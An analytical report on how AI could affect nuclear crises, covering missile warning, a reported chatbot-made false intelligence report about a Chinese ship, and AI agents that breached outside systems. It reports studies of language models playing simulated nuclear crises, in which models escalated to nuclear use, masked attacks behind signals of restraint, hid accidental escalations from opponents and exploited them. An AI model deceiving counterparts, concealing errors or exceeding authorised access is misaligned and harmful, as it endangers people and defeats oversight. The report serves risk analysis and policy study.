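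Faster checking could also give leaders more time. In 1979, officers noticed contradictions within a minute but took nearly six minutes to resolve them. Saving five minutes would help a president a lot when there are as few as three to decide. However, commanders could use the saved time to act sooner instead. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI could speed up decisions so much that people have to rely on it to keep up.

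When false alarms become rarer, people have better reason to believe the ones that still occur. If AI cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, the chance that an alarm in calm times was real would rise from 9 to 50 per cent. That greater trust is justified only if the lower rate also holds in unusual conditions, where AI systems are most likely to fail.

### What AI could make worse

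Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train a warning system on test launches and simulations. A system trained on simulated attacks would probably have classified the 1979 false alarm as a real attack with high confidence, because the data behind that alarm came from a simulated attack. Sunlight at an unusual angle set off the 1983 alarm, and an unfamiliar research rocket set off the one in 1995. A training set might easily lack events like these, and a classifier can assign such inputs to the wrong category with high confidence.

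People also need to understand why a system has raised an alarm. In June 1980, officers could see that the numbers on their screens made no sense. An AI system that combined all the data into one assessment might have turned the same bad numbers into a plausible summary. Calling NORAD helped because its staff could check the sensors themselves, but staff who could not tell how a model had reached its conclusion would be less able to help a caller. A confidence score might not help either, because developers base such scores on past data, and a score may mean little in a situation unlike any in that data.

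Operators may also follow an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. Strategic Air Command's response in June 1980 looks like an example. The controller ordered crews to their aircraft because of one display, although the sensors that fed the command post directly showed nothing. The command later required the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare the display with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft.

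Hart and Goldwater reasonably defended the original order as prudent, because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack and starting their engines does not send them to war. The officers deferred to the display when choosing a minor, reversible precaution, but rejected it when deciding whether an attack was real. The episode therefore gives little indication of how they would have treated a more persuasive display, or one that had been right for years.

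During a conventional war in 2026, the US military used AI to identify potential targets in Iran. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi presents this as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. However, choosing targets is a different task from detecting missiles and usually allows more time for checks.

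### What the nuclear powers are adding

The clearest evidence that AI is entering missile warning comes from the United States. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a request to companies from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, seeks AI software that combines radar, satellite images, video and classified intelligence reports. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. The software must show its reasoning, data sources and level of confidence.

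The request describes software the Pentagon wants to buy, not a system already in use. It covers space and missile threats generally and does not mention nuclear command, but two details matter for nuclear warning. Independent sensor data exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and combining many sensors in one program could remove that independence unless operators keep a separate view of the raw data. The software must also send results directly to other machines, to "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows", and support alerts with or without an analyst.

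Much of the other American work is on missile defence. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that two defence contractors have partnered with AI companies, Northrop Grumman with Camgian and BAE with Scale AI. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, wants to combine AI with tracking satellites and space-based interceptors, and plans a demonstration by 2028. An unnecessary interception would usually do less harm than an unnecessary nuclear launch. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with two former US officials, the hosts list early warning among the areas AI is "starting to creep into".

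The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a more worrying use. Drawing on government documents and contracting records, it reports that AI is entering systems that predict missile launches, so that the United States could disable a missile first. Radar could not disprove such a prediction, because no missile would be in the air yet even if the prediction were right. Checking radar was the most effective safeguard in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Without it, officers would have to argue about an enemy's intentions.

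Russia and China disclose much less. Russia's best-documented weakness is in its sensors. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) concluded that the system could detect a massive attack but was unreliable for smaller ones, though that assessment is more than twenty years old. Postol (2022) claims that poor satellites have forced Russia to adopt a posture of launching automatically under certain conditions. AI could help Russian officers interpret poor data, but it cannot recover data the satellites fail to collect.

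The National Security Archive describes Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s, before modern AI, in case an attack killed its leaders. If the system lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit orders to the missile force. Requiring actual explosions, rather than just a warning of incoming missiles, is a strong barrier against a false alarm if the explosion sensors work.

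Chinese military researchers worry that American AI could help find and strike their country's nuclear missiles, according to a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies reported in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). This worry does not show what China is adding to its own warning system, but it could make a false alarm more dangerous, since a country that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has more reason to launch them on warning.

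### Did the safeguards work, or was it luck?

Officials who reviewed the American alarms concluded that the safeguards had worked. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had been in no way close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. Pikayev made a similar argument about 1995, when Russian officers detected a launch, checked it and informed their leaders as planned. The figures for 1979 and 1980 partly support this view. Officers handled thousands of signals, but only four events reached the threat assessment stage, and none led to a missile attack conference.

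Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the alarms could have turned out worse during Soviet missile tests or a serious political dispute, when officers might have launched bombers or gone further. Sagan regards the alarms as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, and thinks officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly.

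Other evidence supports Sagan on both points. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, one of which led to a threat assessment conference. The chip failed 80 days later. If both had happened on the same night, the sensors would have shown real missiles while the display showed 200 more. On the design, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, blamed poor management and inadequate computers. In 1985, the GAO found that NORAD had fixed some problems but that false events were still occurring.

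A false alarm can also frighten the other side. After the American false alarm of November 1979, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own. An unnamed official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The independent sensors that let one side rule out an attack cannot show the other side that the alert was a mistake.

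The two readings are compatible because they explain different parts of the record. Engineers deliberately linked sensors directly to command posts, and those links worked as intended in 1979 and 1980, but nobody planned the political conditions. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that low tension in November 1979 made officers sceptical from the start, although the National Security Archive describes relations as already difficult. In 1983, tension was high and the radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, so the outcome depended heavily on which officer was on duty.

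False warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and no war followed. This is some evidence that officers remain cautious even when they have reason to expect an attack. But those alarms came before the United States linked its sensors into one computer network in the 1970s and adopted the option to launch under attack, so they are a poor guide to how officers would act in a faster system.

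Operators would probably catch an AI error in missile warning if they had a separate source of data and time to check it, as they caught the computer errors of 1979 and 1980. The danger would be much greater in a crisis, especially if one AI program processed the data from every sensor and leaders were ready to launch on warning.

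## Could an AI accident be mistaken for a deliberate attack?

A government could mistake an AI accident for a deliberate attack, because it usually takes days or months to establish who caused an incident and whether anyone intended it. This error is called misattribution, a term that also covers blaming an event on the wrong actor. In 2026, a chatbot's mistake reportedly brought American troops close to boarding a Chinese ship, and China would have had good reason to see the boarding as an attack.

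### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Its sources said that the claim was false and that a chatbot had produced it.

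According to the Israeli news site Ynetnews, CNN found that the error began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo list. A special operations analyst entered this information into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

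The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Officers might have doubted a chatbot's guess about a cargo list, but they are used to trusting reports in the standard format. They apparently didn't learn that AI had helped produce this report until they looked into it.

By then, preparations were well advanced. *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), a post on the technology site Slashdot, quotes the part of CNN's text that shows how many sources support each detail. Four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said military aircraft were in the air. Ynetnews attributes the claims about boarding and aircraft to all four, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

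Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found the mistake and called off the boarding. It is not clear why they looked again. If every boarding requires such a review, the safeguard is fairly strong, but it could easily fail next time if this check happened only because one sceptical officer asked a question. Officials told CNN that the military and intelligence agencies have no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it, so chance may well have played a part. The officials also had far more time than they would have in a missile alert, since a cargo ship takes days to cross a region.

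This account rests entirely on unnamed sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The two kinds may differ little. The Hindustan Times reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

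Later developments have added political attention but no independent evidence. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three US senators asked for investigations into reported military AI failures. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes a letter to President Trump in which two members of the House of Representatives cited the ship. They wrote that the near miss "could have easily precipitated a war with China", but did not claim to know more about it than CNN had reported.

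### Would boarding the ship have started a war?

One of CNN's sources said that the false report "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) goes further and says that the incident could have led to human extinction. Neither claim follows from the evidence. Even after a boarding, a war would have started only if China had responded with force and the United States had fought back. For extinction, the fighting would also have had to escalate until one side used nuclear weapons, and that alone would not have been enough.

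China has responded to comparable incidents without going to war. In 1993 the United States, relying on faulty intelligence, claimed that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese ship bound for the Middle East, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia. Inspectors found no such ingredients. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had misidentified the building, partly because of outdated maps. China's government rejected that explanation and crowds attacked the US embassy in Beijing, but China did not retaliate militarily.

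The Belgrade bombing also suggests how China would have seen a boarding in 2026. It would have known that armed Americans had seized a Chinese ship on a false pretext during a war in the region. Blaming a chatbot would have been truthful, but it might have sounded no more convincing than blaming an old map did after Belgrade. People would have decided to board, so the act would have been deliberate even though the reason for it was a mistake. If sailors or soldiers had died, both governments would have come under pressure to respond before anyone could prove how the mistake had happened.

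At least one public reaction in China was mild. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the state-owned newspaper Global Times, Shen Yi of Fudan University called for ways to prevent technological failures from becoming security crises. But he was commenting months later on an operation that had not gone ahead, so his calm response is weak evidence of how Beijing would have reacted to a boarding.

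### How investigators identify an intruder

A cyber intrusion, meaning unauthorised entry into a computer system, usually doesn't reveal who is behind it or what they want. Finding this out is called attribution. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe it as work at three levels, which investigators often carry out in parallel.

At the technical level, investigators use activity logs and software the intruder left behind to reconstruct how the intruder got in and what happened next. At the operational level, they compare the tools, servers and targets with those of earlier intrusions to build a profile of the attacker. At the strategic level, officials judge who was responsible and why. This judgement often depends on secret sources, such as intercepted messages, because logs rarely show who gave an order.

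Evidence about who carried out a cyberattack can be misleading. Intruders often route their traffic through other people's computers in several countries, so the address in a log may belong only to the last computer in the chain. They can also copy another group's tools or plant false clues. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted computer systems during the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of the code pointed to North Korea, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged a key clue. The US government charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack in October 2020, more than two and a half years later.

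AI agents make motives harder to judge. Investigators might correctly trace an intrusion to an American company's servers without knowing whether the company, the US government or nobody had intended it. When a human team spends weeks working its way into a military network, the effort is good evidence of intent, but an agent might put in the same effort because it had strayed from an ordinary task.

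Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution warns in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The affected country might be unable to tell whether the system had acted by accident or on orders. The other government would probably deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty, so a denial alone would prove little.

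### Days and months of delay

In 2026 several companies' AI agents entered outside systems without authorisation. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, suffered an attack from 11 to 13 July and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

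Other cases took longer to be disclosed. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in incidents going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The public therefore learned of the earliest incident at least three months after it happened. In Australia, an AI agent gained access to a system belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The government was notified 84 days later, on 10 September.

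Governments have been no faster to name the culprit in well-known attacks by people. The table includes three: the hack of Sony Pictures, the attack on Viasat's satellite internet service as Russia invaded Ukraine, and NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide.

| Incident | Period measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2026 | End of the attack to OpenAI's finding | 7 days |
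| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Discovery to the FBI's accusation of North Korea | 25 days |
| Viasat, 2022 | Attack to Western governments' accusation of Russia | 75 days |
| Medicare, 2026 | Access to notice reaching the Australian government | 84 days |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Outbreak to the US and British accusation of Russia | 233 days |

These periods are not equivalent. The 84 days do not show how long identification took, because victims may receive notice long after a company knows what happened. Governments also tend to reach a conclusion about who was responsible well before they announce it, and some announce it early. Ukraine's security service, for example, blamed Russia for NotPetya within days. In an emergency, intelligence agencies would assign far more people to the investigation and might accept weaker evidence.

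But the Hugging Face case was unusually easy to trace in one respect, because OpenAI could search its own records. A foreign government tracing the same agents would have needed OpenAI's help or a source inside the company. In a crisis between rivals, the victim might not trust the company's help even if it were offered.

A nuclear alert allows far less time. Gates estimated that a US president would have three to seven minutes to decide during a missile attack. No plausible improvement in computer forensics would shorten a week to seven minutes, especially since judging intent is often the slowest part.

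Most intrusions, however, do not require a response within minutes. A government that finds an intruder in a health insurance database can take the database offline, investigate and respond months later. Leaders face a short deadline only if the intrusion affects something they need to survive or to answer a missile attack. If an early-warning satellite stopped sending data during a crisis, for example, they might have to decide whether the failure was an attack before an investigation had begun.

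### Systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces

An intruder could create that situation unintentionally, because some military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this "entanglement" in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). American early-warning satellites can detect launches of both conventional and nuclear missiles, and some communications satellites carry orders to both kinds of forces.

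Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war and one disables the other's early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get through. The victim also needs those satellites to detect a nuclear attack, so it could mistake a limited conventional operation for preparation for a nuclear first strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". It is a form of inadvertent escalation, in which a state intensifies a conflict by doing something it did not expect the other side to see as escalation.

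An AI agent could have the same effect with even less intent. Imagine a military uses an agent to map a rival's regional air-defence network during a standoff. The agent follows a connection to a server that also relays messages to nuclear forces, and inadvertently crashes it. The rival's technicians find foreign software in a nuclear command system and an outage at the same moment. They cannot see the agent's instructions, which mentioned only air defence. Their government might respond by dispersing its missiles or allowing more commanders to launch them. The first country, unaware of what its agent has done, would then see a nuclear power raising its readiness for no apparent reason.

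Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) describes three ways a state might wrongly conclude that someone was undermining its nuclear deterrent. The state could mistake spying for an attack, because an intruder who can copy data can often damage the system too. Malicious software could spread by accident from a conventional system to a nuclear one, or the state could blame the wrong country for a third party's operation. Acton was writing about people using conventional malicious software, but the hypothetical agent would combine the first two problems. It would also be harder to predict than older software, which spreads by rules its programmers wrote in advance.

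Leaders might also take such an intrusion seriously because of their own doctrine. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 stated that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to significant non-nuclear attacks, including attacks on its nuclear forces, their command and control, or its warning systems. This policy doesn't commit the United States to a nuclear response to a hacked server. It was meant to deter attackers, but it can't deter an accidental intrusion.

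Automatic defences could shorten the time further. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, whose proposals The Straits Times also reports, describes a case in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity on its own. The other side mistakes that response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what set it off. Each side's reaction triggers the other's, creating the kind of feedback loop that makes interdependent networks fragile. Jiang wants a military hotline for such incidents, which would help only if both governments answered it.

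How likely this is depends on how well states isolate their nuclear networks, which they keep secret. An agent that came in from the public internet would probably find it very hard to reach a nuclear command system, but one that a military had deliberately placed inside a rival's defence networks would start much closer. Acton's argument also relies on assumptions about how leaders might reason, because nobody has yet had to interpret a damaging cyberattack on nuclear command during a war between nuclear powers.

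### Could a third party set two states against each other?

A catalytic war is one that a third party deliberately provokes between two others. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, discussed the idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). People at the time feared that a smaller power might explode a nuclear weapon in the Soviet Union or the United States and let the victim blame the other. Few countries could have tried this, and any that did would have risked destruction if the victim discovered the truth.

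Trying to start a war takes far fewer resources with cyber operations. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into unclassified US military networks. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and American officials suspected Iraq. Investigators eventually traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them. Without meaning to, the teenagers had created most of the conditions for a war by breaking into military networks and leaving a misleading trail during a crisis that made Iraq an obvious suspect.

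Officials were under no pressure to act before the investigation ended, because the intruders had not damaged anything the United States needed urgently. A third party that wanted a war would also have to create pressure to act quickly, probably by disrupting warning or command systems when the two states already expected an attack. This is much harder than forging a clue in code. No fighting followed the Olympic attack, even though it caused real disruption and left a convincing false trail to a state with which the host country was still technically at war.

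AI agents could make such an operation easier by giving a small group some of the skill and labour it needs. A third party could also try to redirect an agent that belongs to one of the two rivals. Investigators could then correctly trace the resulting intrusion to that rival's servers but wrongly conclude that the rival was responsible. Sisson's warning about compromised systems covers this case.

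Frequent AI accidents could make governments either less or more suspicious of the next one. Governments that have seen several harmless accidents may be slower to assume hostile intent when they find another agent in their networks. But a state that attacks deliberately could then plausibly blame an agent that exceeded its instructions. Once rivals have reason to doubt that excuse, a government that gives it truthfully will find it harder to be believed. Sharing the agent's logs would help, but a military might refuse because the logs would also reveal what the agent was supposed to be doing.

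### States rarely answer hacking with force

The best reason to doubt these scenarios is that states have broken into one another's computers for decades and have almost never responded with military force. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists*, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014) counted cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals had used cyber operations against each other, and these operations were mostly minor.

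Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan tried to explain this restraint in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). A state that wants to retaliate with a cyberattack may not have a suitable one ready, because gaining access to a particular target can take months. Even a prepared attack may do little damage or have unpredictable effects. Launching it also reveals the state's access to the target, so the state may lose a valuable source of intelligence. Military force is available sooner, but cyberattacks seldom do enough damage to justify a military response.

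Public opinion may also discourage escalation. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) reports a survey experiment that presented Americans with attacks on the United States that had comparable effects but used different means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional or nuclear attack. This suggests that people see cyberattacks as a separate, less serious kind of attack even when the damage is similar. The survey gives some idea of how much pressure the public would apply, but it cannot show what a president would do.

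Governments have even used cyber operations to avoid a larger fight. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike, and US forces reportedly carried out a cyber operation against Iranian military systems instead. One exception to this general restraint came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

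No government answered the AI incidents of 2026 with force, which fits the pattern so far. But restraint was easy in these cases because the known victims included an American company and an agency of a US ally, the intrusions damaged no military system, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own models' involvement. Restraint would be much harder if a Chinese company's agent entered an American military network, or an American company's agent entered a Chinese one.

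### Does the record cover AI agents and nuclear systems?

The record reflects restraint by attackers as well as victims. Intelligence services usually choose targets and effects that they expect the other side to tolerate, and they generally avoid anything that might look like the start of a war. Researchers are therefore counting incidents that attackers had already screened for the risk of escalation. An agent's actions outside its instructions have had no such screening, so the history of deliberate operations may make accidental ones look safer than they are.

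Some of Borghard and Lonergan's reasons apply better to agents than others. Most intrusions by agents will still do too little damage to justify military force, and leaders will still hesitate to use it. But an agent that can break into a network on its own could shorten the months of preparation that now slow retaliation in cyberspace. If both sides had such agents, each could retaliate within hours. This might not lead to the use of conventional weapons, but it would leave less time to discover that the first intrusion was an accident.

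The record also contains little about nuclear systems. Even 300 operations without a war would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of war was below about 1 per cent per operation. That limit would apply only to similar operations, and nearly all of the 300 would have been spying, theft or minor disruption. A damaging intrusion into nuclear command during a crisis is a different kind of event, and no public case exists from which to estimate how a government would react.

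The historical record is thinnest for crises in which nuclear command systems may be vulnerable to cyberattack, so the best substitute is a war game. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players work through a crisis between nuclear-armed states. They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon against the other side's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Uncertainty and fear about their own vulnerability did not push teams into immediate nuclear first use, which supports the sceptics.

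In the games, teams with a cyber weapon also tended to trust it too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. Teams that feared for their own command system were more inclined to let lower-level commanders launch weapons, or to automate the decision, so that their forces could still respond if communications failed. The players faced no real missiles, and they knew about the cyber threat rather than having to interpret an unexplained outage. Still, their choices suggest that an accidental intrusion is more likely to change who can launch nuclear weapons than to cause a launch directly. If a false missile warning came some hours later, it would then reach a commander newly authorized to fire, or an automated system, and fewer people would be able to check it before a launch.

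## Would AI advisers make a military crisis worse?

An AI adviser could make a military crisis worse by mistaking an accident for an attack, or by leaving compromise out of the options it gives officials. Language models have made the first mistake in simulated crises, and in the most detailed simulation they never made a concession. But they escalate far more in some experiments than in others, and the experiments don't test whether people would follow the models' advice.

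*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An AI model could still influence those decisions. A staff officer might ask it to summarise reports, estimate the other side's intentions or draft possible responses, and a leader who chooses among those responses may never learn what the model left out.

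The first studies appeared in 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models in Rivera's study were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices.

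### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer and more complex simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

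On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to match the action, so a model could signal restraint while attacking. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw a description of each action but not the number Payne used to rank it.

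At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, meaning one on major cities. All-out nuclear war was rare.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
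| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of only 14 appearances, so GPT-5.2's 14 per cent represents two cases and Gemini's 7 per cent represents one. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

In the study, nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of all nuclear-level moves and after 18 per cent of those that reached tactical use. King's College London's summary of the study, *shall we play a game*, gives 25 per cent for tactical use alone, which makes such strikes look more effective than they were.

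Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of moves. Leaders in the period that inspired the simulation did make concessions. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba, and John F. Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

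The scoring may explain part of this difference. Territory shifted towards whichever side took the more escalatory action, so conceding tended to lose territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Under the rules, all-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a side that launched first could win, whereas real leaders would have to live with the deaths and the retaliation.

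### The effect of deadlines

Nine games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

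In one game, the two sides were competing for mineral deposits and GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a tactical strike and won.

Payne suggests that training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit, though he had no access to the training details. If he is right, a model that looks restrained in a test without a deadline could still give aggressive advice when an officer says time is running out.

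But the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, whereas some of the deadline games had an enemy about to attack or overthrow the model's government. One prompt included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

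The deadline in the game also differs from one in a real crisis because the game ended before the other side could reply, so a model had nothing to lose by striking on the last turn. A president with a few minutes to judge a missile warning would expect retaliation, so the result doesn't show that short warning times would have the same effect.

### Accidents that only one side knows about

Payne's simulation also included random accidents, which come closest to showing whether AI would amplify an initial error. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace that choice with an action one to three steps higher. The game told the side that had the accident that it was unintended, but showed the opponent only the action.

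There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling the opponent what had happened, but no model said that a move was unintended. Some tried to benefit from the accidents instead. After one, Gemini reasoned that it now looked more reckless than it was and could use that reputation to hold on to territory.

Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude had a "consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the well-known human error of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

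An opponent who suspected that a surprising move was deliberate would usually have been right, though. Payne's figures imply that the models made about 650 moves and went well beyond their public signals in roughly 105 of them. Even if every accident was among those 105, more than half of the 105 were deliberate. Claude exceeded its signals in at least 60 per cent of its moves at the higher levels. An honest explanation that a move was an accident might therefore not have convinced an opponent.

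The models' silence is more worrying, because the other side was unlikely to learn of the mistake without an admission. Governments have sometimes admitted their mistakes. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power. Two days later it publicly blamed a technical malfunction and expressed regret, and Pakistan did not retaliate. An adviser that recommended silence after such an accident would remove one of the few things that can stop it from escalating.

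Accidents also caused the worst outcomes attributed to GPT-5.2. It chose several tactical strikes on military targets in one game and a final nuclear warning in another, and the accident rule turned both moves into all-out nuclear war. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the rule caused more all-out wars than the models did, yet the totals include the accidental wars as the models' behaviour.

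Payne explains in the text that both cases were accidents, but the objection to the totals is fair. It may also apply to tactical use, since some of those strikes could have begun as lesser moves. The two cases still illustrate a real danger. Only three steps separated tactical strikes on military targets from the destruction of cities, so a side that had escalated that far had little room for error. Payne chose the accident rates himself, so they don't indicate how often real forces would do something their leaders had not ordered.

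### The same question, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested advice more directly in August 2026. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and 25 each about building nuclear weapons, stopping other states from building them, and arms control. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

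In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these nuclear answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

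The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two headquarters could therefore put the same question to the same model and receive very different advice. An officer who already favoured a nuclear threat could also keep asking until the model recommended one.

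Consistency alone would not make a model safe. Gemini gave the most consistent advice on escalation but also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of answers for North Korea chose a nuclear option, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some differences may be appropriate. But if American officers used such a model to predict North Korea's next move, its answers could make a false missile warning seem more credible.

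### Advice in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), also from August, tested whether the language of a prompt affects the advice. Nine models advised an invented country, Alpha, on the last move of a contest with a rival over resources. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model answered 30 times per language in each of three situations, with Alpha losing, level or comfortably ahead.

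When Alpha was ahead and did not need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing, the rates were close, at 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was ahead. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

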